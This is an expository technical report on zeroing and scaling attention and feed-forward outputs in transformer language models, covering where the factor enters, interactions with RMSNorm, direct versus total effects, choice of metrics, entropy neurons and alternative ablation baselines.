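# Zeroing and scaling attention and feed-forward outputs in language models: effects on next-token predictions

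## What is changed when a component is zeroed or scaled

In zeroing and scaling experiments, a researcher multiplies the output vector of one internal layer of a trained language model by a number. The researcher then runs the rest of the computation as usual, without retraining the model, and compares the new next-token prediction with the original. Multiplying by 0, which papers usually call zero ablation, removes the layer's output. A number between 0 and 1 weakens the output, a number above 1 strengthens it, and a negative number reverses its direction.

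The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which seeks to identify the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace its rise to the limits of examining which words a model attended to. Researchers who had done this found that removing the heavily attended words often had little effect.

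Two papers can both report zeroing layer 12 even though their experiments changed the model in different ways. The difference depends partly on the experimenters' choices and partly on the architecture, so this section starts with the arithmetic of a transformer.

### The transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model documented in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), each vector has 4,096 entries. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of 32 blocks, and each block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. One layer's output can influence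 a later layer only through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

Each block holds two layers. The attention layer brings in information from other positions. It consists of several heads (32 per layer in OLMo 2 7B), and each head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. In a formula adapted from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, head $h$ produces at position $i$ the vector

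$$a^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O$$

where $x_j$ is the (normalised) stream at position $j$, $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W^h_V$ and $W^h_O$ are learned matrices. The heads work independently and the layer's output is their sum. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, takes in only the stream at its own position. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The word "component" covers an attention layer, a single head or a feed-forward layer.

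Write $r$ for the stream at one position as it enters a block, $a$ for the attention layer's output there and $m$ for the feed-forward layer's. The block's update is then

$$r' = r + a + m$$

After the last block the model rescales the stream, a step called the final normalisation. Many recent models use RMSNorm for it, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm:

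$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector, $g$ contains a learned gain for each entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and usually adds a learned bias. An unembedding matrix turns the normalised vector at the last position into a score $\ell_t$, called a logit, for each vocabulary token $t$. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_t = e^{\ell_t} / \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$.

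Most models also normalise a copy of the stream at the entrance to every attention and feed-forward layer, leaving the stream itself unscaled. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) points out that this makes the layers insensitive to the length of the stream vector. Doubling a layer's whole input would therefore have practically no effect, but doubling one component's output can have one because it generally changes the direction of the stream vector as well as its length.

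### Where the factor enters

Scaling puts a factor α in front of one term of the update:

$$r' = r + \alpha a + m \qquad \text{or} \qquad r' = r + a + \alpha m$$

Setting α = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting α = 0 removes the output. Researchers also replace the output with an average output or the output from a different prompt. The first formula equals the ordinary update plus an extra vector, $(\alpha - 1)a$, so the same α can change the stream a lot on one input and hardly at all on another, depending on the size of $a$.

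The $m$ in the first formula hides a complication. In most models the block runs in sequence, and the feed-forward layer takes $r + a$ as its input. Change $a$ and $m$ changes with it, so the update is really

$$r' = r + \alpha a + m(r + \alpha a)$$

Nothing similar happens in the other direction. When the experimenter scales the feed-forward output, attention in that block has already finished.

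Some models run the attention and feed-forward layers of a block in parallel. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, give the block as $x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$, where LN stands for LayerNorm. They chose this layout mainly for speed, because it had increased throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase, with comparable loss early in training. The models in *Pythia* (2023), a suite of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters built for this kind of research, have the same layout. In these models, zeroing an attention layer does not change the output of the feed-forward layer in the same block, and the first feed-forward layer it can affect is in the next block.

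The difference is clearest in the last block, where Pythia's attention layer affects the prediction only through the vector it adds, while in a sequential model it also changes what the last feed-forward layer adds. Comparing the effects of zeroing attention in Pythia and a sequential model therefore does not isolate the role of attention, because the layers are also connected differently.

Multiplying an output is the same operation as multiplying the weights that produce it, provided the experimenter picks the right weights. Place the heads' intermediate results side by side in a vector $z$. The attention output is then $a = zW_O + b$, where $W_O$ is the output-projection matrix and $b$ a bias, and so

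$$\alpha a = z(\alpha W_O) + \alpha b$$

Scaling $W_O$ by α = 0 without also scaling $b$ does not zero the layer, because $b$, a constant vector, is still added to the stream at every position. This mostly affects older models, since recent ones such as Llama, PaLM and OLMo omit these biases, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Elhage and colleagues show that $W_O$ splits into one block per head. Scaling a block scales that head's output but leaves $b$ unchanged, since $b$ belongs to no particular head. Similarly, scaling the feed-forward layer's second matrix leaves that layer's output bias unchanged.

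Earlier matrices are less suitable for scaling a single component's output. Doubling a feed-forward layer's first matrix does not in general double $m$, because there is a non-linear function between that matrix and the output. Scaling $W_V$ scales a head's output, but in many models several heads share one $W_V$. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the 40 heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values (the vectors attention uses to compute its weights and outputs), so editing one value matrix affects five heads at once.

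### Heads, layers and positions

Each attention layer in OLMo 2 7B has 32 heads, and the model has 1,024 heads in all. "Zeroing attention" can mean removing one head, one full layer, or several layers together. The effect of scaling several layers together may not equal the sum of their separate effects, because each layer's output depends on the layers before it. If α weakens layer 10, layer 11 computes its output from an altered residual stream, and layer 11's own factor then multiplies that altered output.

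In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) alter different components and token positions for different tasks. They restore outputs saved from another prompt instead of multiplying by a factor, but they also have to choose which outputs to change. To locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they alter feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject, in five adjacent layers at a time. To study how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people received a gift, they alter one attention head at a time at all positions. They also find that altering a window of layers together gives a more pronounced peak than altering the layers singly and adding up the effects. This difference comes from the method, though a reader who saw only the two plots might attribute it to the model.

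The choice of positions deserves more attention than it tends to get in papers. If the experimenter scales a component only at the last token position, the stream changes only there, and later attention layers still receive the original vectors from earlier tokens. If the experimenter scales it at all positions, the earlier streams change too, so later heads compute their weights from altered vectors and gather altered content. Scaling at the last position therefore tests what the component contributes where the model makes its prediction. Scaling at all positions also tests what it contributes at earlier tokens for later layers to use, so the effect may be much larger.

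In the final block, changing a component's output at every position gives the same next-token prediction as changing it only at the position where the prediction is made, because no later attention layer can carry information over from earlier positions. Scaling the output by scaling the component's weights always changes it at every position.

"All positions" includes the first token, on which many heads place a large share of their attention weight, a pattern known as the attention sink. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting the weight on this token often changed accuracy more than adjusting the weight on others. Zeroing an early component everywhere also alters the vector that all those heads attend to, so a reasonable control is to leave the first position unchanged.

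A "last-position intervention" is also ambiguous when the model generates a long answer. The experimenter may apply the factor to the newest token at each step. Software normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the altered positions accumulate, and after a hundred generated tokens nearly a hundred of them carry the change. If the software instead recomputes the whole text at each step, it applies the factor only to the newest token, and earlier positions lose the change. The same α and layer can therefore produce different texts.

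### Models that normalise a component's output

So far the component's output has gone straight into the stream. In some widely used models it passes through a normalisation first. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, normalise both the input and the output of every attention and feed-forward layer. OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs, and Walsh and colleagues give the attention step as

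$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x))$$

(Their printed formula for the second step has $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ where a sequential block would need $\mathrm{MLP}(h)$. Read literally, that would be a parallel block, so an experimenter should check the code before relying on the equation.)

Multiplying a layer's output by a positive factor α just before root mean square normalisation has almost no effect. Zhang and Sennrich observe that the root mean square of $\alpha x$ is α times that of $x$. The normalisation divides $\alpha x$ by its root mean square, so α cancels. For example, with a gain of 1, the output (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and is normalised to (0.85, 1.13). Halving the output to (1.5, 2) also halves the root mean square, so the normalised vector is unchanged.

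Any negative factor reverses the vector but leaves it at full strength after normalization. A factor of zero does remove the output. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), for example, puts ε inside the square root in its code and sets it to one millionth by default, so a zero vector stays zero. But with the same ε, an output with a root mean square of 1 that is scaled to a hundredth of its size still has 99.5% of its full strength after normalization.

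In this set-up, a plot of the prediction against α would be flat on both sides of zero, with a jump at zero. The jump would come entirely from putting the factor in the wrong place, although it would look like a threshold in the model's behaviour.

The remedy is to apply α to the vector that is added to the stream. The inspection software in *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a layer's output as the value that the layer adds to the stream. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, this means applying α after the output normalisation. The equivalent weight change is then to scale the gain $g$ instead of $W_O$.

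Single heads are harder to remove in isolation, because the normalisation acts on the sum of all heads. For example, if one head contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 4), the normalisation divides their sum by 3.54, and the first head's share is 0.85. If the experimenter zeroes the second head before the normalisation, the first head's share rises to 1.41, even though its own output hasn't changed. To remove only the second head, the experimenter has to divide by the original 3.54.

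The error can be large. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a check on OLMo 3, which has the same design. The separate head contributions should add up to a score of 1. They added up to 3.05 without the normalisation, and to 0.9999 with each layer's original rescaling applied to every head. Llama 3.1, which normalises only inputs, gave 1.0008 with no correction.

The label "post-norm" is ambiguous here because it also describes the original transformer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes that design as normalising after the addition, $\mathrm{norm}(x + f(x))$. This normalisation does not cancel a factor on $f(x)$, because the factor changes the proportions of $x$ and $f(x)$ in the sum.

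### Interventions that resemble scaling

Some papers use similar words for several other techniques that modify a running model. One technique blocks attention between chosen tokens, for instance to stop the last token from attending to the subject of the sentence. The usual method removes those connections before the head's attention weights are normalized to sum to 1. The remaining weights therefore increase, and the head still adds a full-sized output built from the other tokens, whereas zeroing the head removes its output entirely.

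Attention weights can also be rescaled rather than zeroed. Han and colleagues multiply the weight on the first token by a factor γ and then renormalise all the weights. If that token held 0.6 of a head's attention, γ = 1.5 raises its share to 0.69 and shrinks every other weight by 23%. This changes how much each token contributes to the head's output, which may grow or shrink. Rescaling the weights is equivalent to scaling the head's output only if all the weights are multiplied by the same number and not renormalised.

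A steering vector is a fixed direction $v$ that the experimenter adds to the stream with strength $c$, giving $r' = r + a + m + cv$. Scaling instead adds $(\alpha - 1)a$, which varies across prompts and tokens. Scaling can only amplify, weaken or reverse what the component already produces, while a steering vector can introduce a direction that no component produced on that input.

Pruning, the method most similar to zeroing, also removes heads or layers, and much of the zeroing literature began with early studies of head pruning. Kadem and Zheng recount that some of these studies tested heads one by one in a trained model, which is zeroing as this report uses the term. In others, the model learned during training which heads to switch off. Training of this kind, or retraining after pruning, lets the remaining weights adapt to the missing components. Good performance after pruning and retraining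 therefore shows that a network can learn to do without those components, but not how much the original model relied on them.

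## How a scaled output reaches the next-token probabilities

Scaling a component's output can affect the next-token probabilities through the altered vector, through later layers that respond to it, and through the number by which the final normalisation divides. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes using definitions from causal inference, treating the network as a graph of variables that an experimenter can set.

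### Direct and total effect

Let $u$ be the prompt, $Z$ a component's output and $Y$ the quantity the researcher measures, such as the logit of one token. The notation $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$ means that the researcher overrides the component's output with $z'$. If the ordinary output is $z$, the total effect of replacing it is

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

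The second term is the original result, since setting $Z$ to the value it already had changes nothing. In the first term, the model recomputes everything after the component from the altered stream. A plain zeroing experiment measures the total effect with $z' = 0$, and a scaling experiment measures it with $z' = \alpha z$.

For the direct effect, the researcher holds the rest of the model still:

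$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

Here $M$ stands for all the other variables and $m(u)$ for the values they took in the original run. Only the component's own vector differs between the two terms, so a component has a direct effect only at the token position where the model makes its prediction. McGrath and colleagues also keep the divisor of the final normalisation at its original value.

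A layer's total and direct effects can be very different. In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The effects of ablating the last layers were almost entirely direct, since few layers come after them.

### Why the logits bend

The simplest case is the last component in the network, such as the final feed-forward layer, because no later layer can respond to it. Write $a$ for its output and $r$ for the rest of the stream, so that the final normalisation receives $r + \alpha a$. Let $w_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, with the learned gain of the normalisation already multiplied in. Ignoring the tiny constant ε, the logit under RMSNorm is

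$$\ell_t(\alpha) = \frac{w_t \cdot (r + \alpha a)}{\sigma(\alpha)}, \qquad \sigma(\alpha) = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert r + \alpha a \rVert^2}{d}}$$

Suppose the researcher freezes the divisor at its original value, $\sigma(1)$. Then

$$\ell_t(\alpha) = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma(1)} + \alpha\,\frac{w_t \cdot a}{\sigma(1)}$$

which is a straight line in α. Halving the output removes exactly half of its contribution, and zeroing it changes the logit by $-\,w_t \cdot a/\sigma(1)$. A researcher can work this out from a single unaltered run by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix, a method called direct logit attribution. (McGrath and colleagues equate this contribution with the direct effect of zeroing. Strictly, the two have opposite signs, since one is what the component adds and the other is what its removal takes away.)

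With the normalisation live, the divisor also depends on α:

$$\sigma(\alpha)^2 = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\, r \cdot a + \alpha^2 \lVert a \rVert^2}{d}$$

For large α the numerator and the divisor both grow in proportion to α, so the logit levels off:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \ell_t(\alpha) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{w_t \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

This is the logit the model would give if the component's output were the entire stream. At very large scale factors, the curve therefore depends only on the direction of $a$, and the rest of the computation on that prompt no longer affects it. Large negative factors give the same values with the sign reversed.

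The slope of the curve shows what happens under small changes. Writing $x$ for the current stream $r + \alpha a$, differentiation gives

$$\frac{d\ell_t}{d\alpha} = \frac{w_t \cdot a_\perp}{\sigma(\alpha)}, \qquad a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x$$

Only $a_\perp$, the part of the output perpendicular to the current stream, has any effect at first. The part along the stream lengthens the vector, and the normalisation undoes this.

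For earlier components, the final stream is $r + \alpha a$ plus later outputs that also depend on α, usually non-linearly. Freezing the final normalisation then no longer guarantees that the logits change linearly with α. To guarantee that, the researcher has to freeze the later components' outputs as well, which again measures only the direct effect.

### A three-token example

A model with two-entry vectors and a three-token vocabulary illustrates all of this numerically. Let the rest of the stream be (1, 2) and the output of the last component be (2, 0). The normalisation is RMSNorm with no gain, and the unembedding vectors of tokens A, B and C are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The component therefore contributes only to A's score.

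At α = 1 the stream is (3, 2). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+4)/2} = 2.55$, so the normalised vector is (1.18, 0.78) and the logits are 2.35 for A and 1.57 for B. C's logit is 0 at every scale factor. Repeating the calculation for other scale factors gives the table below. The loss is $-\ln p$ for the true next token, assumed here to be A, and the KL divergence is measured from the original distribution (α = 1) to the altered one.

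| α | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Most probable | Loss if A is true | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 2.53 | −1.26 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.06 | B | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | tie | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.06 | A | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | A | 0.25 | 0.06 |
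| limit | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.83 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Zeroing the component lowers A's logit from 2.35 to 1.26, a fall of 1.09. With the divisor frozen at 2.55, the logit would have fallen by 1.57. The actual fall is smaller because removing the component shortens the stream, which lowers the divisor to 1.58, and dividing what is left of A's score by a smaller number gives a larger logit. Some apparent compensation in trained models may arise in the same way.

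B's logit rises from 1.57 to 2.53, although the component contributed nothing to B's score. In the intact model, the component lowers B's logit only by lengthening the stream, and any vector that lengthened the stream equally without changing B's score would lower it by the same amount. A researcher who looked only at B might mistakenly conclude that the component carries information against B.

The gap is even wider for small changes. Reducing α from 1 to 0.9 lowers A's logit by 0.05 if the normalisation is recomputed and by 0.16 if it is frozen. This is because most of the component's output points along the residual stream, and scaling that part slightly has almost no effect when the normalisation is recomputed.

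The direct effect and the effect through the normalisation do not add up to the total effect. In causal inference, the second is called the indirect effect, and it is measured by leaving the component alone but setting everything after it to the values it would take under the ablation. In the example, this means keeping the stream at (3, 2) and dividing by 1.58, which raises A's logit by 1.44. Adding the direct effect of −1.57 gives −0.13, but the total effect is −1.09. The sum differs from the total because the smaller divisor magnifies everything in the stream, which in the indirect calculation still includes the component's own contribution.

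In a trained model the error from freezing can be just as serious. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and compared the result with direct logit attribution, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They looked at the logit of the correct next token. The frozen estimate missed the live result by 49% of its average size, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They then replaced every normalisation's divisor with a constant, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the error fell to exactly zero, as the algebra requires. (They call the live quantity the "direct effect", whereas McGrath and colleagues freeze the divisor, so the same term covers two different measurements.)

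The 49% figure applies to the raw logit of one token. Part of the discrepancy could be a shift shared by all tokens, which doesn't change the probabilities after softmax. The error in the probabilities could be smaller or larger.

### Which output to measure

Papers use several units of measurement to report the effect of zeroing, and the columns of the table show how much the results for the same intervention can differ between units.

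Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a raw logit has no meaning on its own. McGrath and colleagues therefore centre each logit by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. In the example, zeroing lowers A's centred logit by 1.05 whether or not the divisor is frozen. The two results match only because A's logit without the component happens to equal the average, which makes its centred logit zero whatever the divisor.

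The logit difference removes the shared shift without an average, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. The normalisation still affects it. Zeroing lowers A minus B by 2.05 with the normalisation live and by 1.57 with it frozen, so freezing understates this effect even though it overstates the effect on A alone. The main drawback of the logit difference is that someone has to choose the two tokens. If the intervention makes the model predict a third token, the difference may barely change.

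Zhang and Nanda still recommend the logit difference for locating components. Suppose a head in their gift-recipient task raises the logits of all names equally. The head matters for the prediction but doesn't help choose between the two people, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels its contribution.

Probability is easier to interpret but compresses effects near 0 and 1. If the logit difference between the only two plausible tokens falls from 10 to 6, the more likely token's probability barely changes, from 0.99995 to 0.9975. Zhang and Nanda found the same problem near 0. On the altered prompts into which they restored saved outputs, GPT-2 small initially gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head's output could lower that probability by at most 0.03. One head that works against the correct name scored −0.022, which was within their threshold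 of two standard deviations from the mean, and they would have missed it if they hadn't also computed the logit difference. When they altered the prompt more thoroughly, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they could detect neither of the two known harmful heads from probability.

The unit can also change where an effect appears to occur. When Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens in probability, but 1.22 times in logit difference. A claim that a model processes a fact at a particular token may therefore depend partly on the unit used.

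Loss on the true token depends on what the text actually says next, which is information from outside the model. Zeroing the example component raises the loss from 0.44 to 1.57 if A is the true token. If B is true, the loss falls from 1.22 to 0.31, and if C is true, it rises by just 0.05. Increases and decreases can cancel in a corpus average. With A true half the time and B the other half, the average change in loss is 0.11, while the average absolute change is 1.02. The two averages should have separate labels, because the signed average shows whether the component helps prediction on that corpus, while the absolute average shows whether it has any effect.

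KL divergence compares distributions over the whole vocabulary and can be computed without a true token or a chosen pair of tokens. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable alternative for this reason. However, it doesn't show the direction of a change. Halving the component gives 0.07 nats and doubling it gives 0.06, although one moves the prediction away from A and the other towards it. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.47 nats from the original to the zeroed distribution and 0.43 nats in reverse.

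The remaining measure is the most probable token, which is what a user sees when the model always picks its top choice. It is the only measure in the table that changes abruptly. As α falls through 0.5, the answer switches from A to B even though every logit changes smoothly, so a sudden change of answer does not prove a sudden change inside the model. The measure also misses any change that leaves the top token the same, such as when lowering α from 2 to 0.6 reduces A's comfortable lead to a near tie.

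For a last-layer component the flip point follows from the algebra. RMSNorm divides all the logits by the same positive number, which cannot alter their order, so A and B tie where their numerators are equal:

$$\alpha^* = -\,\frac{(w_A - w_B)\cdot r}{(w_A - w_B)\cdot a}$$

In the example this is 2/4 = 0.5, whether the normalisation is live or frozen. The divisor affects the probabilities at a given α but not which token is most likely. LayerNorm's learned bias is an exception, because it adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division. When the divisor changes, the rest of the logit grows or shrinks relative to that amount, and two tokens with close logits can swap ranks.

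### Entropy neurons: acting on confidence through the divisor

Dividing all logits by a larger number doesn't change their order, so a component could make a model less confident without changing its answer. It could do this by adding length to the stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. Suppose the example's vectors had another entry, which is zero for all three tokens, and the component added enough there to double the divisor. The logits would halve to 1.18, 0.78 and 0, and the probabilities would go from 0.64, 0.29 and 0.06 to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16. A would still be the most likely token, but the entropy would rise from 0.81 to 1.00 nats. Entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, is higher the more evenly the probability is spread.

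Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that trained models contain something close to this. They studied individual neurons, which are smaller than a whole component. A neuron here is one entry of the vector between the two matrices of a feed-forward layer, and it adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the stream. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had unusually large output vectors and shifted all the logits by nearly the same amount, and had named them entropy neurons. These neurons were puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a large vector with no use should have shrunk.

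Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these neurons worked through the final LayerNorm. To test this they replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average over a sample of text, giving an altered final stream $x^{-i}$, and measured the absolute change in loss:

$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}) \rvert\,\right]$$

They then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, using 25,600 tokens of web text and testing six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 small. Holding the divisor fixed made little difference to the random neurons' effects, but it made the entropy neurons' effects much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of what they were when the divisor could change.

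The paper's summary index is one minus the ratio of the frozen effect to the live effect. For entropy neurons it is about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The index is not a share of a whole, because the frozen effect can exceed the live one and make it negative. In the three-token example with C as the true token, zeroing changes the loss by 0.71 with the divisor frozen and by 0.05 with it live, so the index would be about −14. A high value is still good evidence that a neuron acts through the divisor, but a low value could also mean that the two routes partly cancel.

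The weights also support this explanation. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small maps the stream's 768 entries to 50,257 logits, and a singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the stream by how strongly they affect the logits. From about the 755th direction on, the effect is close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in the space spanned by these last dozen or so directions. Dropout, a training method that switches off random entries, may help create such a space. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values at the bottom of the ranking.

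The clearest example is neuron 2,378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, the model can predict each token by copying and becomes very confident. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to a further 70%. On six-token repeats that occur naturally in web text, it fell by up to 20%. Stolfo and colleagues describe the neuron's effect on ordinary text as hedging, because it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

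Attention heads in much earlier layers influence this neuron. GPT-2 small has induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, neuron 2,378's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. Part of the head's total effect therefore passes through a neuron six layers later and then through the divisor, and direct logit attribution applied to the head would miss that part.

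Lower confidence after an intervention can also have a cause other than this mechanism. The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which change the entropy by altering the logits directly. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. To tell the two mechanisms apart, the researcher has to run the ablation once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen.

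Baroni and colleagues provided a stricter test with their models without normalisation, which use constant divisors. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing each of the top three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss. In the version without normalisation, the same replacements had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the effect also weakened, but did not vanish, in a control model fine-tuned with normalisation left in place. The model without normalisation was also more confident overall, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86. Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing the effect of these neurons explains all of that difference.

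The evidence is weaker for the claim that entropy neurons don't change a model's answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether they copied the false answer, gave the one learned in training, or gave another answer. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. Among the prompts where the model had originally given another answer, 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. They also reported shifts towards copying of 6.2% for Llama-3-8B, 3.3% for GPT-2 and 2% for Pythia-1.4B.

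Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying in favour of learned knowledge. Their Phi-1.5 results support this only weakly. Of the prompts the model had answered from learned knowledge, 0.4% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% in the control. Some answers still changed, however, and in Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, changing the divisor cannot change the top token, so the neurons there must also alter the logits directly, if only slightly. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the candidates in Llama-3-8B have relatively small output vectors, so a large output vector is not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron.

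The link between induction heads and entropy neurons extends to more realistic text. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) studied models that answer questions from supplied documents. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, while doing the same to random heads made almost no difference. Averaging out the entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers. The induction heads therefore raise confidence by copying the right words from the document and also lower it by activating the entropy neurons. On correct answers, ablating the heads increased both entropy and loss, so copying has the stronger influence there, but this total effect shows only the net result of the two influences.

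It is less clear how much entropy neurons explain differences between models. Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether these neurons were responsible. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions, with very similar weights, and concluded that they cannot account for the difference. But this comparison covers only the weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training. Ablating them in both versions, first with the divisor recomputed and then with it frozen, would settle whether they are.

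## What zero stands for, and what else can replace an output

Zeroing a component's output can do more than remove information about the prompt. Suppose a feed-forward layer adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. That vector carries no information about the prompt, but training fitted every later layer to a stream that contained it, so zeroing the layer could ruin the prediction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state.

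Most components' outputs do vary with the prompt, but they may have a constant part as well. Write $c(x)$ for a component's output on prompt $x$ and $\bar c$ for its average over a reference dataset. Then

$$c(x) = \bar c + \delta(x)$$

where the deviation $\delta$ holds everything that changes from prompt to prompt. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation leaves $\bar c$ in place and removes only $\delta$. If zeroing a component does far more damage than mean ablation, the extra damage comes from losing a vector that was the same for every prompt. A large effect of zeroing is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that the component was processing the prompt at hand.

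### Four replacements

Let $p(x)$ be the model's original next-token distribution, and $p(x; k)$ the distribution after a researcher replaces the component's output with a vector $k$ and lets the rest of the model respond. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage as the average KL divergence over the prompts of a task:

$$D(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x;k)\big)\right]$$

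The four common methods differ only in the $k$ they use. In the table, $x'$ is a second prompt drawn independently of $x$.

| Method | Damage | Assumption | Cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $D(0)$ | Later layers treat a missing output as neutral | None | Removes a constant that later layers need |
| Mean | $D(\bar c)$ | The average output is ordinary and uninformative | A pass over a reference dataset | Misses whatever the component does on every prompt |
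| Resample | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[D(c(x'))]$ | A real output from another prompt is a fair substitute | Repeated random draws | Brings in information about the wrong prompt |
| Optimal | $\min_k D(k)$ | The least harmful constant isolates the lost information | Gradient training for each component and task | The fitted constant may trigger mechanisms the model does not normally use |

Optimal ablation can never do more damage than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling, because it uses the constant that gives the lowest $D$. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, and resampling averages $D$ over many, so none of them can go below that minimum. No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

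The mean is the constant replacement that does the least damage, measured by squared distance, if the rest of the model is linear in the component's output. Transformers are not linear, so the mean can be a poor choice. If a component produces (4, 0) on half the prompts and (−4, 0) on the other half, its mean is (0, 0). Zeroing and mean ablation are then the same operation, and both give later layers a vector that the component never produces.

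"Mean ablation" also covers several interventions, because researchers choose the dataset and decide whether to average each token position separately. Li and Janson averaged across 20,000 prompts, position by position. Their prompts differed in length, so the "average" at the last position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own output. They pooled the late positions to avoid this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools all positions of 96 prompts instead.

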